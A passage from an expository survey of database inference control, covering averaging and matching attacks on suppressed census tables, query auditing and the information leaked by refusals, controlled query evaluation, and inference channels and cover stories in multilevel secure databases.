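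An attacker can still reduce the error by averaging several estimates of the same number. To estimate the number of women, for example, the attacker can add the answers for women under 20 and women aged 20 or over, then do the same for pregnant women and other women. Each split involves different groups, so it gives a new estimate. Denning suggested monitoring users for such patterns.

Averaging still works against official statistics. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes an attack on TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that adds noise to census counts. The attack recovers small counts, including counts of 1, which the tool suppresses. The researchers tested it on synthetic data for ethical reasons, but the Bureau acknowledged that it applied to TableBuilder and said changes were coming. Larger noise would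 help, and later work on reconstruction calculates how much a system needs.

### The price of protecting one cell

Denning and Schlörer judge inference controls by three measures. Security depends on how many sensitive figures an attacker can still obtain and how difficult that is. Information loss covers the harmless figures that a control withholds and the noise it adds to the rest. Cost means the work of setting up the control and running it. For the single sensitive count in their table, the first two measures come out as follows:

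| Protection | What a reader can infer about the count | Harmless information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding that cell alone | Exactly 1 | None |
| Hiding three more cells | 0 to 4 | Three counts |
| Merging columns 4 and 5 by grouping | 0 to 24 | Seven counts, replaced by four sums |
| Merging them by partitioning | 0 to 24 | The same, plus two column totals |
| Rounding everything to the nearest multiple of 5 | 0 to 2 | Every figure may be off by up to 2 |

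Complementary suppression thus removes three harmless cells to protect one sensitive cell, but it leaves every total and all the other cells exact. This is valuable because, as Denning and Schlörer point out, the broader statistics are usually more important. A count of suppressed cells doesn't reflect that difference in importance.

Suppression takes a lot of computation, however, and changes to the database can soon make a suppression pattern obsolete. Denning and Schlörer therefore recommended it mainly for applications that need very high security or very little information loss. They thought a few simple restrictions with a little noise would be enough for many online databases.

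### Suppression in current official statistics

Cell suppression remains the most popular way to protect tables of business statistics, according to Hundepool and colleagues. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it for the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers jobs and pay at more than 10 million workplaces. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) report in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that the Bureau suppresses about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in these tables. The tables go down to individual counties and narrow industries, and the finer the detail, the more cells have only one or two contributors.

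Even this much suppression may not be enough. The Bureau shares ownership of the data with the states and territories, each of which can publish its own statistics. Webb and colleagues warn that a release by Pennsylvania, combined with the national tables, could expose businesses in New York. They also point out that suppression protects only against attackers who add, subtract and multiply by constants, not against those who use more sophisticated statistical methods. Fischetti and Salazar cite work from 1998 in which Sande used ordinary linear programming to extract confidential information from surveys that statistical offices had recently published.

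A newer attack exploits the choice of which cells to hide. In the 4-by-5 table, five values of $x$ fit the totals. Suppose a reader knows that the agency hides counts of 1, and hides other cells only to protect them. If $x$ were 0, 2 or 4, none of the four hidden counts would be 1, and the agency would have had no reason to hide anything. The reader can therefore narrow $x$ to 1 or 3 without any new data. If $x$ is 3, the sensitive count is the one in row 4, column 4.

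*Algorithmic Matching Attacks on Optimally Suppressed Tabular Data* (2019) turns this reasoning into a general method. The attacker fills the gaps in every way that fits the totals, runs the agency's suppression program on each completed table, and discards those for which the program would have hidden different cells. On small and medium synthetic tables, this narrowed the range of possible values for about 46% to 83% of the sensitive cells below the width the program was supposed to guarantee. The attack works on tables of counts, and the attacker must know the program and its settings, but the code of τ-ARGUS, a widely used program, is public, and some agencies publish their thresholds. An agency could make its program choose cells partly at random, but *Matching Attacks on Non-deterministic Algorithms for Cell Suppression Problem for Tabular Data* (2022) extends the attack to such programs.

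## 1979 to 2013: auditing past queries and the information in a refusal

Unlike a statistical agency, the operator of an online database can't check everything before release, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. But the system can log the questions it has answered and check what each new answer would reveal when combined with the earlier ones. Computer scientists call this query auditing. It is attractive because users get exact answers to the questions they choose, until one more answer would expose somebody.

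*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) shows that checking each question separately can fail even if users can't make up their own groups. In its example, nine people have given money to political parties. The database reports 12 totals, each for a group of three people who share an industry, a party, a region or a degree of favour with the administration, so a minimum group size of three would allow every question. The total for the sugar industry, \$120,000, covers contributors 4, 5 and 6. The total for the Northeast, \$90,000, covers contributors 1, 4 and 5. Subtracting the second from the first shows that contributor 6 gave \$30,000 more than contributor 1. With six more totals, a user can express all the other contributions in terms of contributor 1's in the same way. The three Republicans' contributions then add up to \$1,104,000 minus nine times contributor 1's. Since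 the reported Republican total is \$564,000, contributor 1 gave \$60,000, and the other eight amounts follow.

### Limits on overlap

These subtractions work because the groups share members, so one remedy is to limit how much they may overlap. Dobkin and colleagues analysed a system that gives sums for groups of exactly $k$ people, but refuses if a group shares more than $r$ members with an earlier one. A user who starts out knowing nobody's value then needs at least

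$$1 + \frac{k-1}{r}$$

questions to find someone's. To isolate one member of the first group, the user has to cancel out the other $k-1$, so each of them must appear in at least one later group. A later group can include at most $r$ of them. Every value the user already knows reduces the $k-1$ by one.

For groups of 100 with an overlap of up to 10 people, the minimum is 11 questions. If groups may share only one person, it is 100, and Dobkin and colleagues give a method that needs $2k-1$, or 199. The method is easiest to follow for groups of three. The user arranges six people in two rows of three and keeps the target, person 7, separate. The user then asks for the sum of each row, and for the sum of each column plus the target:

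$$x_1+x_2+x_3, \qquad x_4+x_5+x_6,$$

$$x_1+x_4+x_7, \qquad x_2+x_5+x_7, \qquad x_3+x_6+x_7.$$

No two of these groups share more than one person. The last three sums together contain each of the other six people once and the target three times, so subtracting the first two sums leaves $3x_7$.

With groups of 100, this attack requires a database of at least 9,901 people. With fewer than 5,050, no series of sums can isolate anyone, because there aren't enough people to form the groups. Other statistics can be just as revealing as sums. If the system reports medians of $k$ values and doesn't limit overlap, an attacker needs at most $\frac{3}{2}(k+1)+2$ questions to determine somebody's value, or 152 for groups of 99.

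Dobkin and colleagues concluded that a system could protect its data by limiting both the number of questions and the overlap between the groups they cover. But ordinary statistical work needs groups that overlap heavily. Denning and Schlörer give the example of the total salary of all employees and the total for the men. Every man is in both groups, so the system would have to refuse one of the totals. Once it had published any figure for the whole database, it would have to refuse almost everything else. Denning and Schlörer dismiss overlap limits as of no practical interest. Adam and Wortmann add that, for typical group sizes, the minimum number of questions an attacker needs is too low to be a hindrance.

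### The audit expert

Overlap is only a rough sign of danger. In a company with hundreds of women, a query for everyone's total salary and a query for the men's overlap heavily, but together they reveal only the women's total, not any one person's salary. A better system would work out exactly what the answers imply together. Denning and Schlörer believed that Fellegi was the first to suggest this, though he didn't offer a practical method. At first, auditing meant reading through the logs by hand. *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) described a way to automate it, called the audit expert.

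The audit expert is a program that protects confidential numbers, such as salaries, in a database that answers questions about sums. It represents each answered question as a row of a matrix with one column per person, with a 1 if the sum includes that person and a 0 if it doesn't. Users can add and subtract the answers they have received and multiply them by constants, and the program does the same with the rows, using row reduction. If a new question would produce a row with only one non-zero entry, the user could calculate that person's salary, so the program refuses to answer.

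Suppose the database has three people, and a user asks for $x_1+x_2$ and then $x_2+x_3$. Subtracting the second row from the first gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows still involve two people. The user knows the difference between $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the sum of $x_2$ and $x_3$, but no one's salary. The user then asks for $x_1+x_3$, which is the row $(1,0,1)$. Subtracting the first reduced row from it gives $(0,0,2)$, or twice $x_3$. An answer would reveal $x_3$, so the program refuses. If the salaries were 20, 15 and 18, the three sums would be 35, 33 and 38, and a user who had all three could calculate $x_3=(33+38-35)/2=18$.

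Any two of these sums are safe together, so the program refuses whichever is requested last. After the first two answers it would also refuse the total of all three people's values, because subtracting $x_1+x_2$ from the total leaves $x_3$. If the user had asked for the total first, the program would have given it and then refused every pair. How much the database releases therefore depends on the order of the questions. An administrator with a list of everything users wanted could try to pick the largest safe set from it, but Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that this problem is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in general, like the search for the best suppression pattern.

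The matrix needs at most $N-1$ rows for $N$ people, because the program can drop any question whose answer follows from earlier ones, and $N$ independent rows would determine every salary. Checking a new question takes on the order of $N^2$ steps, which is about a million for 1,000 people and a trillion for a million people. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases.

Auditing takes less computation when the questions are restricted. Adam and Wortmann report a version for sums over ranges, which are groups of people next to each other in some fixed order. It needs only about $N$ steps per question as long as there have been fewer than $N$ questions. *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* (Shieh and Lin, 1999) reports that Chin's scheme prohibits updates to the data, because otherwise the time and storage it needs would grow without limit. *Towards a Practical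 Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* finds that the audit expert is efficient enough for large databases in a static mode, but a static system gives up much of what distinguishes an online database from published tables.

### Ranges and yes-or-no data

The audit expert detects only exact disclosure. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) shows that it can miss answers that confine a value to a narrow range. Suppose a user learns that models A and C of a product had combined sales of 200, and that models A and B had combined sales of 4,200. Row reduction can't isolate any model's sales, so the audit expert classifies both answers as safe. But sales can't be negative, so model A sold at most 200, and model B must have sold between 4,000 and 4,200. The width of that range is at most 5% of B's true sales.

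If users know the range of the data, they can learn about individual values from even a single sum. For example, if two numbers between 1 and 3 add up to 5, neither can be less than 2.

To catch such cases, the system can use linear programming, as statistical agencies do for suppressed cells. For $m$ questions about $n$ people, Li and colleagues put the computation required on the order of $mn^{5.5}$, compared with $mn^2$ for the audit expert. With 1,000 people, the first figure is about 30 billion times the second. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for whole-number data, though it becomes manageable if users may ask only about ranges.

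Yes-or-no data, such as whether someone has a certain diagnosis, have the tightest limits of all. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four people:

$$x+y+w=1, \qquad y+z=1, \qquad x+z=1.$$

If the values could be any numbers, there would be infinitely many solutions, such as $x=y=z=0.5$ and $w=0$. But suppose each value is 1 for someone who has the diagnosis and 0 for someone who doesn't. The last two sums show that $x$ and $y$ are equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would then be at least 2. So both are 0, which means that $z$ and $w$ are 1. The audit expert would have permitted all three counts, even though together they reveal whether each of the four people has the diagnosis.

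*Auditing Boolean Attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2003) proved that deciding whether a set of such counts exposes anyone is coNP-complete, so here too no known method is fast in every case. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) extended the analysis to data with more than two possible values and to other types of query. It found that even when a system can quickly check whether the answers determine a value, checking whether they narrow it to two possibilities can be intractable.

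These results concern the worst case, and a system can avoid the difficulty with a simpler test that refuses some harmless questions. Kleinberg and his co-authors proposed one for yes-or-no data. It permits a set of counts if everyone in the database has a counterpart with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same groups. Swapping the two people's values would leave every count unchanged, so a user can't tell which of them has the diagnosis. But the test depends on the true values, which creates a problem that researchers on statistical auditing long overlooked.

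### Users who pool their answers

A log of what each user has asked doesn't protect against users who share their answers. If one user obtains $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2+x_3$, and a colleague obtains $x_1+x_3$, neither can calculate a salary alone, but together they can calculate all three. Adam and Wortmann considered this a serious obstacle to auditing in practice.

The system could keep one log for all users, as if they were a single person. This stops them from pooling answers, but each user's questions then limit what the others can ask. For a database of 1,000 salaries, the audit expert would release at most 999 independent sums, however many users there were and however long they used it. Someone could deliberately ruin the database by asking useless questions until nothing else was safe to answer.

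Auditing may be stricter than it needs to be. To solve the equations, an attacker has to know exactly who is in each group, and Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, thought few real users would know this. They thought it was too early to rule auditing out.

### What a refusal reveals

Refusing to answer a question can reveal information if the decision to refuse depends on the true answer. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) show this in *Denials leak information*, which expands a 2005 conference paper.

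Shmatikov's slides include an example from Nissim. A database contains three confidential numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the answer is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the system refuses because the answer would expose someone. The largest number can't be less than 5, since the sum would then be below 15. If it were 6, say, the user wouldn't know which of the three it was or what the other two were, so the system would have had no reason to refuse. Only an answer of 5 would expose anyone, because then all three numbers must be 5, so the user learns all three from the refusal.

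Refusals can also leak approximate values. Suppose three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would let a user narrow one of them to a range of width 1. A user asks for $d_1+d_2$, and the system refuses. This happens only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so both numbers are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for $d_2+d_3$, and the system answers 50. That rules out the high values, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are between 0 and 1, and $d_3$ is between 49 and 50. The system allowed the second question because it checked only its earlier answers and did not account for what the refusal had revealed.

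Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that some auditing methods that others had proposed would let an attacker expose a large fraction of the people in a database in this way.

The audit expert doesn't have this flaw. Its decisions depend only on who is in each group, not on anyone's salary, so a user who knew the groups could run the same program at home and predict every refusal. Kenthapadi and his colleagues turned this property into a general requirement. An auditor is simulatable if its decision on a new question $q_t$ depends only on what the user already has, namely the questions so far and the earlier answers:

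$$\text{decision}_t = f(q_1,\dots,q_t;\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The auditor decides without using the true answer $a_t$, so a refusal can't reveal anything about it. To be safe, the auditor has to consider every set of data that fits the earlier answers and refuse if the new answer would expose someone in any of them. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same idea to a system that models an attacker's beliefs as probabilities. In one example, the system rejects a question if the answer would lead the attacker to assign a probability above 0.15 to the true secret. Because a rejection could itself reveal the secret, the system checks the rule for every possible secret, not just the real one.

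A simulatable auditor refuses many questions that it could have answered safely. Once it has revealed that three numbers add up to 15, it must always refuse to give the largest, even if the numbers are 4, 5 and 6. With yes-or-no data, an auditor that must decide without looking at the answer and must rule out any exact disclosure would have to refuse every count, including the first. If a user asks how many people in a group have a diagnosis, for example, the answer might be "all of them", which would expose everyone in the group.

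Kenthapadi and his co-authors showed that simulatable auditing can work under the exact definition if users ask only for maximums. For sums, they proposed a probabilistic definition, in which an answer counts as a disclosure if it substantially changes the probability that someone's value lies in a given small interval. This definition tolerates a small risk of disclosure, but the system has to assume how likely users thought each value was before their first query.

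*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes another method, which calculates everything that a refusal reveals and uses this, along with the earlier answers, in later decisions. In the example with numbers between 0 and 100, such a system would have refused the second question as well. Keeping track of past refusals isn't enough on its own, though, because a single refusal exposes the three numbers when they are all 5.

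### Refusing and lying

Kenthapadi's thesis says that previous work had overlooked the leak. That is fair of work on statistical auditing, but Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet had analysed the problem in 1983, in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*. They studied databases that answer questions about individual facts, where some facts are secret and users can draw logical conclusions from the answers.

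The safety of a refusal depends on whether users know which facts are secret. Suppose a hospital's system refuses a question only when the true answer would reveal a secret, and a user knows that it protects the HIV status of patients who have the virus. If the user asks whether a certain patient has HIV, a refusal means yes. A user who didn't know what the system was protecting couldn't be sure of that. To be safe even against users who do know, the system can refuse whenever either possible answer would reveal a secret, whichever answer is true. Simulatable auditing uses the same principle.

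Another strategy is to lie. *Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 1995) describes a system that tracks what the user believes and gives a false answer only when a true one would reveal a secret. If the hospital's system says "no" for every patient, whether or not they have HIV, the user learns nothing from the answer. The difficulty is keeping the lies consistent with everything else the user knows and with the answers to anything else they might ask.

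Biskup and Bonatti compared the two strategies in 2001 and combined them in 2004, in a line of research called controlled query evaluation. The differences show up in a slightly larger example. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the fact that a patient has hepatitis B and the fact that a patient has HIV. Users know that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for these two diseases. For each patient, a user asks whether the patient takes the drug, has hepatitis B and has HIV, in that order:

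| Strategy | Patient who has hepatitis B and takes the drug | Patient who has neither disease and doesn't take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing only | Yes, refused, refused | No, refused, refused |
| Lying only | No (a lie), no (a lie), no | No, no, no |
| Combining them | Yes, refused, refused | No, no, no |

A system that only refuses can answer truthfully about the drug, because the user learns that the first patient has one of the two diseases but not which one. But it also has to refuse harmless questions about the second patient, since otherwise a refusal would mean yes. A system that only lies can't confirm that the first patient takes the drug, because denying both diseases would then contradict that answer. It therefore has to hide that at least one of the secrets is true, as well as each secret itself. The combined system answers truthfully if that is safe, lies if only the lie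 is safe, and refuses if neither is. This avoids both problems, but users can no longer trust every answer they get.

The strategies also need different assumptions about what users know at the start. Refusing and the combined strategy can both work as long as a user's background knowledge doesn't already imply any particular secret. Lying also requires that the user doesn't know that at least one of the secrets is true. Someone who has seen the first patient collect the drug from a pharmacy already knows that at least one is true, and would also recognise the system's first answer as a lie.

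In every case, the system has to know what the user already knows. If a user has heard from a friend that the first patient tested negative for HIV, and the system doesn't account for this, a truthful "yes" to the question about the drug reveals that the patient has hepatitis B.

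## 1987 to 2002: inference channels in multilevel secure databases

A system that refuses or lies has to examine each question as it arrives. Designers of multilevel secure databases hoped to do most of that work in advance, by choosing labels so that nobody could derive a secret from items they were cleared to read. From 1987, researchers developed ways to find and correct labels that allowed such derivations.

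### Labels, clearances and a secret salary

From lowest to highest, the labels and clearances in US government databases are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Users may not read anything above their clearance. *Multilevel Security (MLS)*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, gives a second basic rule, from 1973, that users may not write to anything below the level at which they are working. Otherwise, a malicious program could copy secrets into an open file. A label can cover a column, a record or a single value.

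Neither rule stops a user from reasoning about the data. The US Department of Defense graded secure systems from D up to A1. Ashby and colleagues observe that an A1 system prevents inference no better than one graded B1, the lowest grade that enforces labels.

Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give the example of a company where everyone of the same rank earns the same salary. Suppose it has these four employees:

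| Employee | Department | Years of service | Rank | Salary (Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Workshop | 2 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Bloom | Workshop | 7 | 2 | $55,000 |
| Castro | Design | 3 | 2 | $55,000 |
| Dunn | Design | 9 | 3 | $70,000 |

The salary column is Secret and the other columns are Unclassified. A separate Unclassified table, the pay scale, lists the salary for each rank. Using only Unclassified data, an employee with no clearance can look up Dunn's rank, find rank 3 in the pay scale, and conclude that Dunn earns $70,000.

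The rule behind this inference is a functional dependency. A set of attributes $X$ functionally determines a set $Y$, written $X \to Y$, if any two records that agree on $X$ must also agree on $Y$. Here, the dependency is RANK → SALARY. To find a salary, the user needs to know both the dependency and the salary for each rank. Su and Ozsoyoglu assume that attackers have these figures.

### Cutting every route

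The obvious repair is to make the rank column Secret as well. But suppose staff know how the company promotes people. Workshop employees start at rank 1 and designers at rank 2, and both move up one rank after five years. Department and years of service then determine rank:

$$\{\text{DEPARTMENT}, \text{YEARS}\} \to \text{RANK}.$$

Dunn is a designer with nine years of service, so Dunn has rank 3 and earns $70,000. The second dependency, of rank on job and years of service, was harmless while anyone could read the ranks. Once ranks are Secret, they need protection from inference too.

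Su and Ozsoyoglu give a condition that prevents such leaks. Write $L(A)$ for the label of attribute $A$. Every dependency $X \to Y$ must satisfy

$$\max_{A \in X} L(A) \ge L(B) \quad\text{for every } B \in Y.$$

In words, at least one attribute on the left must have a label at least as high as every label on the right. One is enough because a user needs all the attributes on the left to make the inference. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that if every dependency on the designer's list meets this condition, so does every dependency that follows from them, such as the one from department and years straight to salary. The designer therefore doesn't have to check the implied dependencies, whose number can grow exponentially.

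In the example, each repair has a different cost:

| What the company makes Secret | How an uncleared employee can still find Dunn's salary | What uncleared staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries only | From rank and the pay scale | Nothing further |
| Rank | From department, years and the pay scale | Ranks, which show who can approve an order |
| Rank and years | No exact route | Ranks, and the lengths of service that supervisors use to plan training |
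| Rank and department | No exact route | Ranks, and the departments that everyone needs to direct their requests |
| The pay scale | From rank, if the employee also has rank 3 | The figures that recruiters put in job advertisements |

Both routes go through the pay scale, but making it Secret would not fully hide it. Su and Ozsoyoglu point out that employees know their own rank and salary, so they also know what everyone else of that rank earns. The condition guards only against exact disclosure. If rank and years are Secret, a user can still infer from Dunn's department that Dunn earns either $55,000 or $70,000.

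Su and Ozsoyoglu compare repairs by giving each attribute a weight for its usefulness at each level and counting the drop in total weight as information loss. Suppose the total drops by 5 if rank is made Secret, by 8 for department and by 3 for years. Rank has to be Secret in any case, so the safe choice with the least information loss is to make rank and years Secret, for a total loss of 8.

With more dependencies, the choice becomes harder. Suppose rank follows from department and years, from years and office, and from office and department. None of these three attributes belongs to every pair, so the company has to make two of them Secret as well as rank. With 20 such pairs, there are more than a million ways to pick one attribute from each. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the choice with the least information loss is NP-complete, like several of the problems in suppression and auditing.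 They still proposed an exact method, because they expected most databases to have few dependencies.

A more modest goal is a minimal set of upgrades, in which no upgrade can be undone without reopening a channel. Dawson and colleagues studied how to find such sets in *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks* (1999). In the salary example, rank with years and rank with department are both minimal, although the first costs 8 and the second 13.

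Sometimes a designer can't raise the necessary label, because the item is already public knowledge or the law requires its publication. And some leaks may be too small to be worth closing. Jajodia gives an example in a workshop paper that Burns (1993) included in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. An aircraft's destination is Secret, but the amount of fuel it needs is a clue to where it is going. If many destinations require the same amount, it may be better to accept the leak than to give everyone who fuels planes a Secret clearance.

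### Searching the design for channels

In a real database with hundreds of attributes, designers may not notice that a second route exists. Morgenstern's *Security and Inference in Multilevel Database and Knowledge-Base Systems* (1987) proposed a general way to look for one. It defines the "sphere of influence" of a set of items as everything someone could infer from them. If the set contains department, years, the promotion rule and the pay scale, the first inference adds rank and the second adds salary. A designer can also start from a secret item and work backwards to find all the lower-level items that contribute to it.

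Morgenstern's method also covers partial inferences. It uses a measure that he developed with Denning, which gives the share of the uncertainty about $y$ that disappears once someone knows $x$:

$$\text{INFER}(x \to y) = \frac{H(y)-H_x(y)}{H(y)}.$$

In the four-person company, someone who knows only how many people earn each salary has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about a given employee's pay. Knowing the employee's department reduces that to 1 bit, so the measure is one third. Knowing the rank and the pay scale removes all the uncertainty, so the measure is 1.

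According to Ashby and colleagues, Denning and Morgenstern themselves saw two serious drawbacks. The remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine in practice, and the measure ignores how much computation an inference takes. For example, an attacker could usually recover the original text of an encrypted message by trying every key, but this may take far too long to be a real threat. In another paper from Burns's collection, Garvey, Lunt and Stickel write that Morgenstern's approach had proved impractical to implement.

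Hinke's 1988 method is simpler. The designer draws the database as a network, with entities as points and relationships as lines, and a program looks for a second path between two points that are already connected. In the example, a Secret line connects employees to salaries, but an Unclassified path through rank and the pay scale also connects them, so the labels are inconsistent. The method finds chains of simple links, but Ashby and colleagues note that it misses more complex inferences.

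The research institute SRI International used the same idea to build DISSECT, a tool that Qian and colleagues described in 1993. It reads the definitions of a database's tables and follows the references from one table to another. If a Secret chain of references and an Unclassified one connect the same two tables, it reports a possible channel. It can also look for columns in different tables that contain the same type of data, because a user could match records on them. The designer decides which channels to close and how undesirable raising each label would be, and DISSECT can then raise the labels automatically.

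A person still has to judge whether two paths mean the same thing. A path from an employee to an office and then to that office's salary budget connects the employee to a pay figure, but not to the employee's own salary. Raising labels to block this path might withhold information from users without protecting anyone's salary.

### Facts that the database does not contain

These searches find only the connections that someone has written down. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel show how easily a designer can miss one. In their example, names and salaries are both Unclassified, and only the connection between them is Secret. The designer therefore puts names in one table and salaries in another, with different record numbers, and uses a Secret table to match the numbers.

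The designer then adds each employee's start date to the salary table. The date isn't sensitive, but colleagues may remember when someone joined. If only one person started on a certain day, anyone who knows the date can find that person's salary. Moving the start date to the table of names closes the channel without taking anything away from users, but a program could not have determined from the database that the date identifies people.

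Garvey and his co-authors therefore suggested using abduction, which looks for the assumptions needed to complete a proof. A program tries to prove that a user could learn the secret, and where it lacks a fact, it assumes one. Here it would report that the salary is at risk if a user knows the employee's name and start date, and if few people share that date. A security officer then judges how likely users are to know this. The program can score each assumption and proof step by difficulty, so that it ranks an easy inference above one that needs many unlikely facts. These scores are estimates of what users know and how they reason, and Garvey and his co-authors acknowledge that the probabilities involved are hard to obtain.

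### Searching the stored data and the queries

*Inference Detection in Database Systems*, from the University of California, Davis, points out that a database can contain dependencies that aren't specified in its design. For example, job title does not determine salary in general, because vice-presidents may earn different salaries, but it may do so for lower-ranking jobs. A search of the records could find this dependency even though the design doesn't include it.

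In *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, Yip and Levitt describe a system that logs each user's queries and the records returned, then applies six rules to work out what the user could infer from them. Suppose the company lets analysts see salaries without names. An analyst asks for the salaries of everyone with rank 2, and gets $55,000 twice. The analyst then asks for the names of designers with rank 2, and gets Castro. Everyone in the second answer is also in the first, so the analyst can infer that Castro earns $55,000 without using the pay scale.

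Other rules detect inferences from overlaps and differences between answers, much as a query auditor does for sums. The system can apply its rules repeatedly, adding each inferred answer to the log as if the user had asked for it. If two users seem to be cooperating, it can analyse their queries together.

Monitoring queries also avoids some unnecessary secrecy. A search of the database design may find an inference path that no user ever follows, and the designer may then raise classification labels for everyone. A monitoring system need not act until a user has collected most of the pieces needed for an inference. Yip and Levitt warn that such monitoring inevitably takes a lot of computation, though tests of their prototype suggest that it could be practical when users retrieve only a small part of a large database. The UC Davis researchers aimed to force attackers to make more queries,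 which might then be noticed as unusual behaviour, rather than to detect every inference.

Thuraisingham's 1987 paper, *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, had proposed another way to check queries, by adding a reasoning program to the database. Ashby and colleagues describe a later prototype from her group at MITRE, a US research organisation, that modified queries according to security rules, the records already released and some outside knowledge.

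Stored data can help protect against inferences that use outside knowledge nobody has listed. Ashby and colleagues report a 1994 argument by Marks that if a chain of reasoning leads reliably from visible data to hidden data, the database must show a pattern linking them, even if some links in the chain lie outside it. A designer who finds two people of the same rank with different salaries therefore knows that no reasoning from rank alone can give an exact salary. But patterns can also arise by coincidence, so a system that blocked every such pattern would hide some data needlessly.

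### Cover stories

A database can show uncleared users a false item instead of hiding the real one. It does this through polyinstantiation, or storing different versions of the same record at different security levels. Denning and colleagues proposed the technique in 1987 to solve a problem with record names.

The University of Tennessee slides describe a Secret record listing the ship Wombat's destination as the Persian Gulf. An uncleared user tries to enter a record listing it as Norfolk. If the system rejects the entry because the Wombat already has a record, the user learns that a secret record exists. If it replaces the old record, someone without clearance has destroyed secret data. The system therefore keeps both versions and treats the classification label as part of the record's name. Uncleared users see Norfolk, which can serve as a cover story. According to the workshop summary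 in Burns's collection, the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command was building a system in 1991 that needed such cover stories for mission destinations.

The company could protect Dunn's salary in the same way, with a Secret record that shows rank 3 and an Unclassified one that shows rank 2. An uncleared employee would then infer a salary of $55,000. But the Unclassified record can't list Dunn as a designer with nine years of service, because that implies rank 3. The company would have to change the years as well, perhaps to four, and anyone who remembered when Dunn arrived would notice. As with a database that gives false answers, each false item has to fit everything else that users can see or already know. Cover stories also mislead honest users, such as a supervisor who plans Dunn's training from the false record.

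### Aggregation

The aggregation problem arises when an organisation considers a collection of items sensitive although each item is harmless. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is Unclassified. Ashby and colleagues distinguish aggregation, where the owner has given the collection itself a higher label than its parts, from inference, where lower-level items reveal a particular higher-level item.

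Aggregation can involve items of different kinds, such as names and salaries. Ashby and colleagues call this data association. A fairly simple solution is to store the connection in a separate table with a higher label, but an example from Garvey and colleagues shows that the tables must then contain nothing else that lets users match the records.

Collections of the same kind of item are much harder to protect, because someone has to decide how many are too many. Ashby told the 1991 workshop that rules for some US Army systems classified a set of more than five records as Secret, although smaller sets were Unclassified. A user could get around this limit by asking for five records today and five more tomorrow. The designer could instead divide the data into blocks and give each user access to only some of them. If there are 1,000 items and more than 300 together would be sensitive, the designer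 can make ten blocks of 100 and give each user three. That stops any one user from collecting too many, but it denies people individual items they need for their work, and users can still pool what they have.

Ashby and colleagues think an organisation should first ask what it is trying to protect. For the telephone book, that might be the agency's size, the names of certain employees or the existence of a department. Often the rule about quantity turns out to be an attempt to prevent an inference. In their example of a technology company, each employee's degree subject is Unclassified. The whole list is classified because it could reveal which critical technologies the company works on, though nobody can say exactly how many entries that would take.

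The US rule on classifying compilations requires a similar justification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association must itself meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. Officials therefore cannot classify a collection just because it is large. The rule covers when officials may classify a collection, but a database still needs a way to detect that a user is assembling one.

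### What no program can decide

Thuraisingham proved in 1990 that the general inference problem is undecidable, which means no program can correctly determine, for every database and set of inference rules, whether a user could derive a secret. Garvey et al. explain the difficulty for rules in first-order logic, which can express general statements such as "all birds can fly". If a secret follows from the visible data, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end, and the designer can't tell whether there is no channel or the search just hasn't found it yet.

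The result does not apply to every database. A program can check the company's two dependencies immediately, and it can always settle the question for a finite list of facts with simple if-then rules, though this may take a long time. The designer therefore has to choose between rules simple enough to check and rules closer to how people reason, and neither choice helps with facts that nobody has listed.

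One way to prevent all unauthorised inferences is to label everything Secret and give every user a Secret clearance. As Ashby and colleagues point out, many people would then have access to information they shouldn't see, and staff would have to review much of the system's output before releasing it to anyone outside. Most designers therefore label only some items Secret and leave some inferences possible.

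### Hiding single values

When Farkas and Jajodia surveyed the field in 2002, researchers could look for inference channels either while designing a database or while users were querying it. According to *The Inference Problem in Multilevel Secure Databases* (Chen, 2005), repairs at the design stage often classify too much data, while checking queries against the data keeps more of it available but takes a lot of computation.

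Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, objected that earlier work on inference through dependencies prevented only exact disclosure. Their system lets people mark single values in their records as sensitive, and it hides as few other values as it can. It aims for a guarantee called full deniability. Write $I(c \mid V)$ for the values that a user thinks a sensitive item $c$ could have, after seeing a version $V$ of the database and applying all the listed dependencies. If $V_0$ is the version with everything hidden, full deniability requires

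$$I(c \mid V) = I(c \mid V_0)$$

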